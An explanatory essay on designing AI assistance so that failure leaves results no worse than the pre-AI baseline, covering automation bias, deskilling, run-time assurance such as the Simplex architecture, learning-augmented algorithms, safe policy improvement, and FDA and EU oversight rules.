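# Designing AI assistance so that failure falls back to the unassisted baseline

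## What it means for failure to fall back to the unassisted baseline

AI assistance is software that helps people with work they already did without it, such as reading scans, flying aircraft or writing programs. Some of it only advises, and some acts on a person's behalf. Its defenders often argue that if it fails, people can disregard it and work as they did before. In medicine, the usual version is "the doctor can always ignore it". On this view, patients gain if the AI is good, and if it is bad, the doctor overrules it and they get the care they would have had anyway.

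Official guidance relies on the same idea. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before using them. In the article's example of ignoring an output, an endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. The doctor may overrule the tool, but must then document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the flag turns out to be right, the doctor may be liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis.

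So "can ignore it" describes what the doctor is permitted to do, which doesn't settle whether patients end up no worse off. That is a factual question, and evidence could refute the claim that when the AI fails, results are no worse than they were before it was introduced. "Fail-to-baseline" is a descriptive label for this property, not an established technical term. Testing for it requires a baseline and a definition of failure, and both are less obvious than they look.

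### Two baselines

The original baseline is how well people did the work before they had the AI, with the staff, tools and procedures of that time. Current unaided performance is how well people do the same work today with the AI switched off. The two are equal on the day the AI is installed. After that, unaided performance can rise above the original baseline if people get better training, or fall below it if they get out of practice.

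The result of a test depends on which baseline the evaluator picks. Suppose a hospital tests for outages by switching the AI off and comparing the results with current unaided performance. A department cannot fail this test, because switching the AI off is how one measures current unaided performance. It would pass even if its staff had forgotten half of what they knew. Only the original baseline, from before the AI was introduced, makes failure possible and the test worth running. An organisation that did not measure that baseline before buying the AI has to reconstruct it from old records, for a mix of cases that may since have changed.

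AI developers face a similar choice in their safety policies, where they often judge a new model by the risk it adds. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI with one that includes the riskiest models already available. Under the second baseline, each model can seem to add only a small, acceptable risk while the total risk keeps growing. Assistance tools have the same problem if each new version is compared only with what the staff can do today, because no single comparison will show a slow loss of ability.

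### Missing help, wrong help and wrong action

Missing help is a failure in which the AI system gives no output and the user knows it, as in an outage. Wrong help is incorrect advice, or silence where there should have been a warning, from a system that looks normal. A crashed tool whose screen still reads "no findings" therefore gives wrong help. A wrong action is a failure in which the AI itself changes something in the world that it should not have.

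These failures require different things of people. In an outage, someone has to do the work without the assistant. When the assistant gives wrong help, someone has to notice the error, even though the screen looks the same as when the help is right. When it takes a wrong action, even noticing promptly may be too late, because the file is gone or the patient has taken the drug.

A system can fall back to the unassisted baseline for one kind of failure but not for another, so a claim that it "falls back safely" is incomplete unless it specifies the failure. Take a tool that marks suspicious areas on X-rays. When its server is down, an experienced radiologist reads the images without it and loses little. When the tool leaves a tumour unmarked, the same radiologist may be reassured by the lack of a mark and miss a tumour they would have caught unaided. Conversely, a clinic whose doctors carefully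 check every piece of advice may handle wrong advice well but be unable to cope with an outage, because it has booked twice as many patients as its doctors can see without the tool.

People can make different decisions when an AI openly withholds its help than when they have no AI at all. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with AI scores for three possible causes. Their analysis covers the predictions that a filter had flagged as harmful, nearly all of which were wrong. Clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time with no AI and 50% of the time when they saw these scores. When the system withheld the scores and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician, accuracy was 55%, which did not differ significantly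 from 62%. But clinicians then missed 42% of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31% with no AI, a significant difference. Some may have read the withheld score as a sign that the disease was absent. The screen still showed scores for the other causes, so a complete outage might affect people differently.

### Fail-safe, fail-operational and graceful degradation

Engineers have older terms for what a system does when part of it breaks. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) found that car engineers used these terms inconsistently and proposed exact definitions based on the idea of a safe state, in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. It uses "fail-degraded" for what others call graceful degradation, such as a car engine's limp-home mode, which lets the driver finish the trip slowly.

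| Term | What happens after the failure | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | The system stops its function and moves to a defined safe condition | A limit on acceptable risk |
| Fail-operational | The function continues safely at full performance | The performance of the fault-free system |
| Fail-degraded | The function continues safely at lower performance | The same limit on risk, with performance below normal |
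| Fail-to-baseline | People do the work, with a faulty AI or none | Results before the AI arrived |

Computer security uses similar terms. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *fail safe* as ending system functions in a way that prevents damage to specified resources, and *fail soft* as shutting down only the affected functions that are not essential.

Unlike the other rows of the table, the last one sets a standard for how well people work after the machine fails. An AI tool that detects its own fault and shuts down with a clear message is fail-safe if the shutdown itself creates no unreasonable risk. It is fail-to-baseline only if the people who take over do as well as their predecessors did without it. A tool can also be fail-to-baseline without being safe in the engineers' sense, because the old way of working may have been dangerous.

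Two of the engineers' habits are also useful for AI assistance. Stolte and colleagues apply every term relative to a specific combination of faults, and a single combination that the design does not cover invalidates the claim for the whole system. The engineers also count the human as a component. A driver who can take over is a fallback layer in an ordinary car's safety concept. Highly automated vehicles lack this layer, and *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023) concludes that fail-safe designs are no longer sufficient for them. The claim that a doctor can ignore the AI likewise treats the doctor as a backup, usually without anyone checking that the doctor can still do the work without it.

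The engineering terms also have a gap, because Stolte and colleagues' definitions assume that the specification is sufficient and that designers have fully considered the limits of the technology. When an assistant gives wrong help, the hardware and software are often working as built, so there is no fault in that sense to trigger a shutdown.

### The four conditions

Advisory systems can fail to fall back to the unassisted baseline in three ways, which later evidence supports to different degrees. The best known is automation bias, the tendency to give automated output too much weight and check it too little. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, notes that this bias can operate even when the output contradicts other evidence or the clinician's own judgement. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission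 errors, in which a person does something wrong because the system advised it. Formal authority offers little protection, because the system can already have reshaped the judgement of the person who makes the final decision (*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, 2026).

Deskilling occurs when people lose the ability to do work unaided, or never acquire it, because the AI does the work for them. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* describes deskilling as a decline in judgement and practical ability after long reliance on AI, and identifies it as a particular concern in training. A trainee who has always had the tool has no earlier experience of working without it to fall back on.

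Workflow removal is a change in the organisation. Once a tool performs well, managers may take away the staff, time, equipment or procedures that the unassisted work needed. Each step can be reasonable, and saving labour is often why they bought the tool. But a second reader who has left the hospital cannot step in during an outage, and a doctor with four minutes per patient cannot do a ten-minute check of the tool's advice. In a Lancet viewpoint excerpted in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human review often becomes cursory approval, partly because of such time pressure.

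When an advisory system gives no help, retained skill and an intact workflow are roughly enough for performance to fall back to the unassisted baseline. People must still have the skill they had at the original baseline, and the organisation must still have enough people, time and equipment to do the job without the AI. When the system gives wrong help, people also need independent judgement, so that the wrong output does not pull them away from a right answer they would have reached alone.

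For systems that act, a fourth condition is that someone must be able to stop or undo their actions. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* describes a shift in medicine from tools whose output a human checks before acting to agents that operate on their own while humans monitor them. For diagnostic agents, *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) proposes that buyers ask whether a patient or clinician can stop an output from taking clinical effect before a human has reviewed it. If not, the paper considers the deployment irresponsible, however well the system performs. The other conditions still apply, because a stop button is of little use if nobody has the skill or time to recognize when to press it.

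Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* reports a commentary in which van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen call for knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. These requirements concern the review of outputs, so a hospital could meet them all and still be unable to do the work during a long outage.

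The four conditions do not include the AI's accuracy. A more accurate model fails less often, which matters a great deal for total results, but accuracy does not by itself help people when the model does fail. It may even make those failures harder to handle, if long success gives people less reason to check.

### An invented example

Suppose clinicians working alone are right in 80% of cases, and in 80% of every kind of case. They get an AI that is right 90% of the time. With its help they are right in 92% of the cases where the AI is right and in 50% of those where it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 50% = 87.8%. Per 1,000 cases it looks like this:

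| | Cases | Right without AI | Right with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 900 | 720 | 828 | +108 |
| AI is wrong | 100 | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 800 | 878 | +78 |

Average accuracy rises by 7.8 percentage points, but accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong falls 30 points below the baseline. A decline in the AI's performance can also be hard to see in the average. If assisted accuracy on each kind of case stayed the same, the AI's own accuracy could drop from 90% to 72% and overall accuracy would still be slightly above the 80% baseline.

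The tool may well still be worth buying for the seventy-eight more correct decisions per thousand. But the argument for it has to be that its gains outweigh its losses, because the claim "no worse off if it fails" would be false. Somebody has to weigh those gains and losses, taking into account that they fall on different patients.

Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, work through the same problem with illustrative numbers for cancer diagnosis. Their table compares what the clinician decided for each patient with the AI and what she would have decided without it. Among 1,000 patients, 200 have cancer, and the clinician finds 145 of them alone and 160 with the AI. That gain of 15 consists of 25 cancers found because of the AI and 10 missed because of it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems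 Based on Prediction Sets*, define such losses formally. For each case, *a* is 1 if a person alone gets it right and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the same for that person using the system. The counterfactual harm on that case is max(0, *a* − *b*), so successes on other cases cannot cancel it. Nobody can observe the same person deciding the same case for the first time both ways, so estimates of this harm need assumptions about how people would have behaved. Most experiments make only the weaker comparison of average accuracy on the cases where the AI fails.

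Suppose that some years later unaided accuracy has fallen to 74%, through lost skill or lost staff, and the AI goes offline. The clinicians get 740 cases in 1,000 right where their predecessors got 800, so losing the AI now also leaves accuracy below the original baseline. If assisted accuracy is still 87.8%, an evaluator who compares it with current unaided performance will credit the AI with a gain of 13.8 points instead of 7.8, because unaided accuracy has declined.

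### Measuring results when the AI is wrong

Most experiments on AI assistance report something like the bottom row of the first calculation. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of the earlier work, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update covering generative AI, found the same pattern in 1,955 results from 420 papers, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of the two.

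This is good evidence that assistance usually helps, but it doesn't show what happens when the AI fails, because each result mixes cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people had to detect fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Out of 100 reviews, the AI was wrong on 27, and the combined score of 69 could mean that people corrected all of those errors or none of them. Vaccaro and colleagues also state that the update's estimates do not establish what happens to learning or skill retention over the long term.

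*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) offers measures that fit the question better. A person records one decision before seeing the AI's advice and another after. Using only the cases where the advice was wrong, Liu computes the accuracy of the initial decisions (B⁻), the accuracy of the final decisions (CP⁻), and the difference, Δ⁻ = CP⁻ − B⁻. In the invented example, these would be 80%, 50% and −30 points.

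Liu applied them to data that other researchers had published. In a study of judgements about art, the accuracy of 244 people fell from 51.2% before wrong advice to 34.0% after it, a loss of 17.2 points. In a dermatology study, the accuracy of 223 participants with an average of 15 years' experience in the field fell from 51.0% to 43.9%, a loss of 7.1 points. The loss was smaller, at 1.6 points, among 258 people planning trips. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it was unsure. They found no loss where the suggestions were wrong. Accuracy was 5.3 points higher than without help, but the difference was not significant.

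Accuracy with wrong advice and unaided accuracy have to be measured on the same cases, because the cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. If Liu had compared the dermatologists' 43.9% accuracy with their unaided accuracy on easier cases, the comparison would have blamed the AI for errors caused by harder images. This kind of error can be large. In the trip-planning data, final accuracy after wrong advice ranged from 20.9% to 72.1% across six versions of the task, but most of that variation was already present in people's initial answers and so doesn't reflect how well they withstood bad advice.

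The difference Δ⁻ is a flawed target because someone can bring it to exactly zero by rejecting all advice. Wrong advice then does no harm, but in the invented example that person stays at 80% everywhere and gives up the 78 extra correct decisions per thousand. The art study showed a milder form of this problem, as participants who lost less to wrong advice tended to be less accurate when the advice was right. Liu therefore asks researchers to report accuracy under both good and bad advice.

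The initial decision in such an experiment also measures current unaided performance. People may have used the tool for years by then, and they may make less effort because they know advice is coming. Suppose clinicians' unaided accuracy had slipped from 80% to 74%. If they then resisted every piece of wrong advice, they would score a perfect zero on Liu's difference while remaining six percentage points below their original baseline. Detecting that gap requires a measurement of their accuracy from before the AI was introduced.

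## Algorithms and controllers with a proven fallback

Some algorithms and control systems that rely on machine learning have a proven limit on how badly they can perform when the learned part is wrong. They have no human in the loop, so automation bias and deskilling cannot occur. The proofs also show what must be given up to get a guarantee and what it assumes.

### Renting or buying skis

In the ski-rental problem, a skier doesn't know how many days the season will last. Renting skis costs 1 a day, and buying them costs 10, after which skiing is free. Companies face a similar choice between paying for cloud servers on demand and reserving them for a year. A skier who knew the season's length would pay 1 per day or 10 in total, whichever was less. The competitive ratio of a rule for deciding when to buy is the largest possible ratio of its cost to this optimum.

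Without advice, the best fixed rule is to rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. In a season shorter than 10 days, this costs the same as the optimum. In a season of 10 days or more, it costs 19 and the optimum is 10, so the competitive ratio is 1.9. For a general price *b* the ratio is 2 − 1/*b*, which is why textbooks say the rule never costs more than twice the optimum. Every other buying day has a worse ratio. For example, buying on day 9 costs 18 if the season ends that evening, when renting throughout would have cost 9, and buying on day 11 costs 20, when buying on the first day would have cost 10.

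Suppose the skier gets a forecast and follows it, buying on the first day if it predicts at least 10 days and otherwise renting throughout. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, revised from a 2018 conference paper) shows that this strategy is optimal when the forecast is right but that its losses have no limit when it is wrong, since a skier given a forecast of 5 days would still be renting on day 100.

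Their own rule follows the forecast only partly. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how closely, with a smaller λ giving the forecast more weight. If the forecast is at least *b* days, the skier buys at the start of day λ*b*, rounded up. If it is shorter, she waits until day *b*/λ, rounded up. With *b* = 10 and λ = 0.5, she buys on day 5 after a long forecast and on day 20 after a short one.

The consistency of such a rule is its competitive ratio when the forecast is right. If the forecast correctly predicts a long season, the skier rents for fewer than λ*b* days and then buys for *b*, so she pays at most (1 + λ)*b* in total, while the optimum is *b*. If it correctly predicts a short season, the season ends before she would have bought, and she pays exactly the optimum. The consistency is therefore 1 + λ.

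Robustness is the worst ratio over all forecasts, however wrong. After a long forecast, the worst season ends on the day she buys. She has again paid at most (1 + λ)*b*, but renting throughout would have cost at least λ*b*, so the ratio is at most (1 + λ)/λ, or 1 + 1/λ. After a short forecast, the worst season lasts long enough for her to buy. She pays at most *b*/λ in rent plus *b* for the skis, while the optimum is *b*, so the ratio is again at most 1 + 1/λ.

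For λ = 0.5 the guarantees are 1.5 and 3. Some examples of what the skier pays:

| Forecast (days) | Actual season (days) | Optimum | No advice | λ = 0.5 | Full trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 10 | 19 | 14 | 10 |
| 30 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 14 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 19 | 29 | 100 |

A correct forecast of 30 days saves the skier 5 compared with the rule without advice. But if the season ends on day 5, she pays 14 rather than the 5 she would have paid without advice. The rule is therefore not fail-to-baseline, because a wrong forecast can leave her worse off than no forecast, although her loss has a proven limit. A missing forecast does no harm, since she can still buy on day 10. Setting λ = 1 removes the loss from a wrong forecast, but only because she then buys on day 10 whatever the forecast.

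With a price of 10, no fixed rule can benefit from good forecasts without a worse guarantee. To pay less than 19 in a long season, the skier has to buy before day 10, and if the season ends on the day she buys, she pays at least twice the optimum instead of 1.9 times. Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, prove more generally that for a large buying price, any fixed rule with consistency 1 + λ has a robustness of at least 1 + 1/λ, so Kumar and colleagues' rule is the best possible.

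Randomness helps but doesn't remove the trade-off. A skier who draws her buying day from a suitable probability distribution can reduce the expected ratio to *e*/(*e* − 1), about 1.58, without a forecast. Wei and Zhang show that a randomised rule with robustness γ must have a consistency of at least γ ln(1 + 1/(γ − 1)). For γ = *e*/(*e* − 1), this bound is also *e*/(*e* − 1), so a skier who keeps the full guarantee can't guarantee a better ratio even when the forecast is perfect.

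*Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026) extends the ski-rental trade-off to covering the links of a network. Wei and Zhang also study how to minimise the sum of the completion times of two jobs of unknown length that share one processor. Splitting the processor evenly gives a total of at most 4/3 of the optimum. An algorithm with forecasts can achieve 7/6 when they are right, but then its worst case is 3/2, and no algorithm can improve on that pair of ratios. The trade-off is less definite for caching, where a computer decides which data to keep in fast memory. Wei and Zhang cite a caching algorithm that does far better with perfect predictions and stays within a constant factor of the best possible worst case.

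### The Simplex architecture

Unlike the skier, who makes one purchase, a flight controller issues commands continuously, and a fallback is useful only if it takes over while the aircraft can still recover. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described a design for this problem, the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system most of the time. A simple, verified controller stands by, and a verified decision module switches between them.

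In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved a slow program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, without adding, changing or deleting items, then run a quick check that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the list. This system is fail-to-baseline for correctness, because the output is correct whatever the fast program does. A failed attempt wastes at most the time it was allowed.

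It works because checking that a list is sorted is easier than sorting it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, recommend such a guard when a result is hard to construct but simpler to check. Control commands often can't be checked this way, since nobody may know in advance whether a command is right. Sha instead checks the state the command would lead to. Even a poor command is safe to try if the simple controller could recover from that state.

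Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is complex and new, while its secondary controller is based on the 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. The fallback here is close to the original baseline because it is the older way of flying.

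*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois course slides based on slides by Sha, uses a reliability model to show why the backup should be simple. In this model, a component that fails on average after 10 years has a 22% chance of still working after 15 years. Three copies that decide by majority vote have only a 13% chance, because at least two of them have probably failed by then. One copy with a backup one-tenth as complex has an 89% chance. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the switch to the backup always works, and either assumption can be wrong.

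#### The recoverable region

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all safety limits. An admissible state is also recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system within those limits from then on. The difference matters for anything with momentum. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes a car 3 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 3 metres per second. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but a system that waits for an unsafe state will intervene too late.

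Engineers compute the recoverable region from a model of the physical system, so damage to the system can make that region wrong. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) gives the example of a cart that balances a pole. Damaged wheels increase friction, and the cart may then be unable to recover from states that were safe under the old model. The paper's design adds a monitor that estimates how far the system has departed from the model, and a backup controller that tolerates such changes up to a known bound. The design still depends on every sensor and actuator working. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) notes that guarantees for robots that learn likewise do not cover abrupt changes beyond the assumed bounds.

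A region can also be so small that the advanced controller brings little benefit. If engineers can prove recovery only from a few mild states, the simple controller takes over constantly. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) treats the description of this region as the main constraint on safe switching.

#### The switching rule

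*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one rule for switching between the controllers. The advanced controller may continue if the system would stay recoverable with that controller running for one more control interval and the simple one running from then on. Every step then starts and ends in a recoverable state, so the system never leaves the recoverable region. Another method is to shrink the region by the distance the system could travel in one time step, and to switch to the simple controller at the edge of the smaller region. In Crenshaw's car example, the simple controller must keep the car 0.5 metres from the wall, but the advanced one may drive only while the distance is at least 0.75 metres.

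This argument holds only if the check and the handover finish within the time the designers assumed. Otherwise, the car will have used up its margin before the simple controller acts. Sha requires proof that the simple component runs within its time limits and that faults in the advanced software can't corrupt it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) states that run-time assurance needs a backup and a condition for switching to it, so an alarm alone is not enough.

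The switching rule also limits the advanced controller's authority, a safeguard that matters again in the Boeing 737 MAX case. The rule prevents the system from entering an irrecoverable state, whereas software agents that delete files often rely on undoing the deletion afterwards.

#### The monitor

The decision module gets the state of the system only from sensors. Crenshaw notes that the early Simplex prototype, which balanced an inverted pendulum, could not have prevented a fall caused by a faulty or corrupt sensor. More generally, the architecture protects only properties it can monitor, and only against faults the developers anticipated.

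Learned perception adds to this problem. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) considers a controller whose safety proof assumes perfect perception. If a neural network misreads the lane markings in fog, the proof no longer covers the car. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that a safety filter can fail together with the planner if both use the same corrupted camera stream or map. The backup may still be sound, but nothing triggers the switch to it. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves a limit on what any filter can achieve when it sees only part of the state, so better software can't fully make up for missing information.

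### Run-time assurance for learned controllers

Run-time assurance is the wider family of designs that monitor an unverified component and override it when necessary. The approach suits neural networks because the network itself doesn't have to be verified, and the backup may not have to be either. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance proof of the backup controller with checks while the system runs. In its case study, neural networks occasionally issued unsafe commands to groups of F-16 aircraft, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. With this kind of design, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the system can always return to the last safe trajectory it computed.

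*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, applies the design to obstacle detection in self-driving cars. An earlier version paired the car's neural networks with a conventional detector that uses lidar, a laser distance sensor. The detector provably finds any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance, which yields a maximum safe speed. When the detector found a critical obstacle that the networks had missed, the system could only bring the car to a full stop.

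In the new version, if the networks' plan violates a constraint, the safety layer first reports which one and requests another plan. If the second plan passes the check, the car follows it, and otherwise the safety layer takes over. The proof follows directly from what Bansal and colleagues assume, which is that every plan the check approves is safe, that the car starts in a state from which the safety layer can always keep it safe, and that the layer stays within the conditions for which its claims hold. The guarantee concerns whether an obstacle exists, so it doesn't help when a network detects a child but classifies the child as a traffic cone.

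Others extend the pattern to language models and similar general-purpose systems. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, make Simplex the run-time layer of a larger scheme for vehicles and robots. They argue that a model's good benchmark scores do not show that the whole system fails safely. *GURU* (2026) puts a rules engine between learned software agents and a verified tier of validated tools, such as solvers and collision-avoidance algorithms.

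This approach depends on whether someone can write an adequate check. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, support external guards but concede that a guard for perception may itself need AI, preferably of a different kind from the system it guards. They say that correctness is hard to specify and check for general assistants that write software or handle correspondence. Many AI assistants are of this kind, which is one reason organisations leave the checking to people.

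A safe fallback can also do much less than the original baseline. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most such systems for cars protect local safety, for example by avoiding a collision or staying on the road, but do not account for whether the car can still complete its trip. A car that stops safely on the hard shoulder has met its guarantee, even though the human driver it replaced would probably have reached the destination.

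### Safe policy improvement

Safe policy improvement explicitly compares a new way of working with the old one. It is a part of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action to take in each state. A policy is the rule that gives the action for each state, or the probability of each possible action. Safe policy improvement aims to use records of an existing policy in use to compute a new one that is very unlikely to be much worse than the existing one.

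The method in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) counts how often each action occurs in each state in the records. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the old one's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to whichever other action looks best. Suppose the old policy takes action A 60% of the time in some state, B 30% and C 10%, and the records contain hundreds of examples of A and B but only four of C. With a threshold of 10, the new policy still takes C 10% of the time and gives the other 90% to the better of A and B. It keeps C even if the four examples look terrible, because four examples are weak evidence. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a variant that drops rarely recorded actions when they look bad, but labels only the copying version "safety-proven".

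*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) states the guarantee with two parameters, an admissible loss ζ and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected performance is at most ζ below the old policy's. Despite the name "safe policy improvement", the new policy may therefore be slightly worse than the old one, and with probability up to δ it may be a lot worse. Because the guarantee concerns average performance, the new policy can also do worse in particular cases, as in the previous section's invented example of clinicians.

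The proof also assumes that the records come from running the old policy in the environment where the new one will work, so the guarantee no longer applies if the environment changes. The learner must also know the old policy or estimate it from the data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantee needs a substantial amount of data for every state-action pair. The experiments in the 2019 paper used a threshold of just 10 because it seemed the best compromise in practice.

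Existing guarantees mostly cover fixed data and problems small enough to list every state in a table, according to *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025). The paper extends the theory to neural networks that learn while acting, by keeping each update close to the current policy. Its algorithm matched or exceeded strong competitors on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. The baseline then moves with each update, which is harmless if every update is a true improvement. If each update is allowed to lose up to ζ, however, the losses can accumulate. An organisation that repeats the procedure ten times, treating each new policy as the next baseline, could end up 10ζ below its original policy even though every update met its guarantee.

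### A baseline that does not change

All of these guarantees rely on a fallback that stays the same when advice is added. The rule "buy on day 10" works as well after a thousand forecasts as it did before the first. The 747's control laws don't degrade while a newer controller flies the aircraft, and the recorded policy in safe policy improvement doesn't change. When engineers do alter part of such a system, they know it. *Who Improves the Robot?* calls for joint checks of detection errors, response delays and the ability to recover whenever the policy, the monitor or the backup changes.

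In Sha's own examples, a person is the component that nobody can verify, and simple software is the fallback. For instance, a patient presses a button for more morphine after major surgery, and the pump must keep the patient safe however often that happens. AI assistance usually reverses these roles by making a person both the monitor and the backup for a machine. That person can lose skill over several years without any event that would prompt anyone to check it again.

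A human fallback also fails Sha's requirement that faults in the advanced component not corrupt the simple one. The decision module in a Simplex system can reject a bad command without affecting the simple controller, but a doctor has to read the AI's advice to reject it. Wrong advice can then impair the doctor's own judgement, as it did in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

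## Wrong AI advice to nurses and physicians

Both US and EU law rely on clinicians to judge an AI's advice for themselves. In the United States, whether medical software counts as a medical device depends partly on this assumption. The assumption corresponds to the first of the four conditions, independent judgement, and researchers can test it by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

### Independent review in US law

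In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device, including clinical decision support, which helps health professionals make decisions about a patient's care. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since divided clinical decision support into "device" software, which it regulates like other medical devices, and "non-device" software, which is exempt.

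Software is exempt only if it meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets roughly as follows:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
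4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

Criterion 4 is the legal version of the idea that a doctor can always ignore the software's advice. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by explaining in plain language whom the software is for, what data it needs, and how they built and tested the algorithm. The output should also show what is unknown about the individual patient, such as a missing test result. In one of the FDA's examples, software lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease, identifies the practice guidelines it applies, and describes how the patient's data match them. The FDA also assumes in this example that the decision is not urgent and that the doctor has enough time and training to understand the guidelines.

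The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a 2022 version, and reissued it with revisions on 29 January. The 2026 guidance is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation. Such software still fails Criterion 3, because the FDA regards one specific answer as directing the professional. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. This policy can now cover a program that recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms and earlier treatment.

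The guidance also changed the legal basis for regulating software for urgent decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), another law firm's analysis, says the 2022 version excluded such software under Criterion 3, and the new one excludes it under Criterion 4. Covington sees no change in the overall approach and notes that the FDA still has not defined when a decision is "time critical". In the agency's examples, software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can escape enforcement, but the same software remains a regulated device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA's slides for developers, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), classify an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device for the same reason.

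The new placement makes the FDA's reasoning clearer. The agency now explains that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user has too little time to consider other information. Its only reference for this is a 2004 conference paper on time-critical decision support. The FDA evidently accepts that a clinician's right to disagree offers little protection without time to use it, and it assumes that review works when there is enough time.

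Criterion 4 concerns the software's intended use, and a developer can meet it largely through good documentation. The FDA says that developers may sometimes need usability testing, but its recommendations do not include measuring what clinicians decide when the software is wrong. The criterion also does not cover how hospitals use the software. If a clinic halves its appointment times after buying the kidney software, its doctors may no longer have time to read the guidelines, even though the developer's intended use has not changed. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality is more cautious about human review. Its text on AI and diagnostic safety says that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently.

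### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU makes human oversight one of the requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, not a reason to exempt them. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations and detect anomalies. In the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, they must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act names. They must also be able to disregard or override an output and stop the system.

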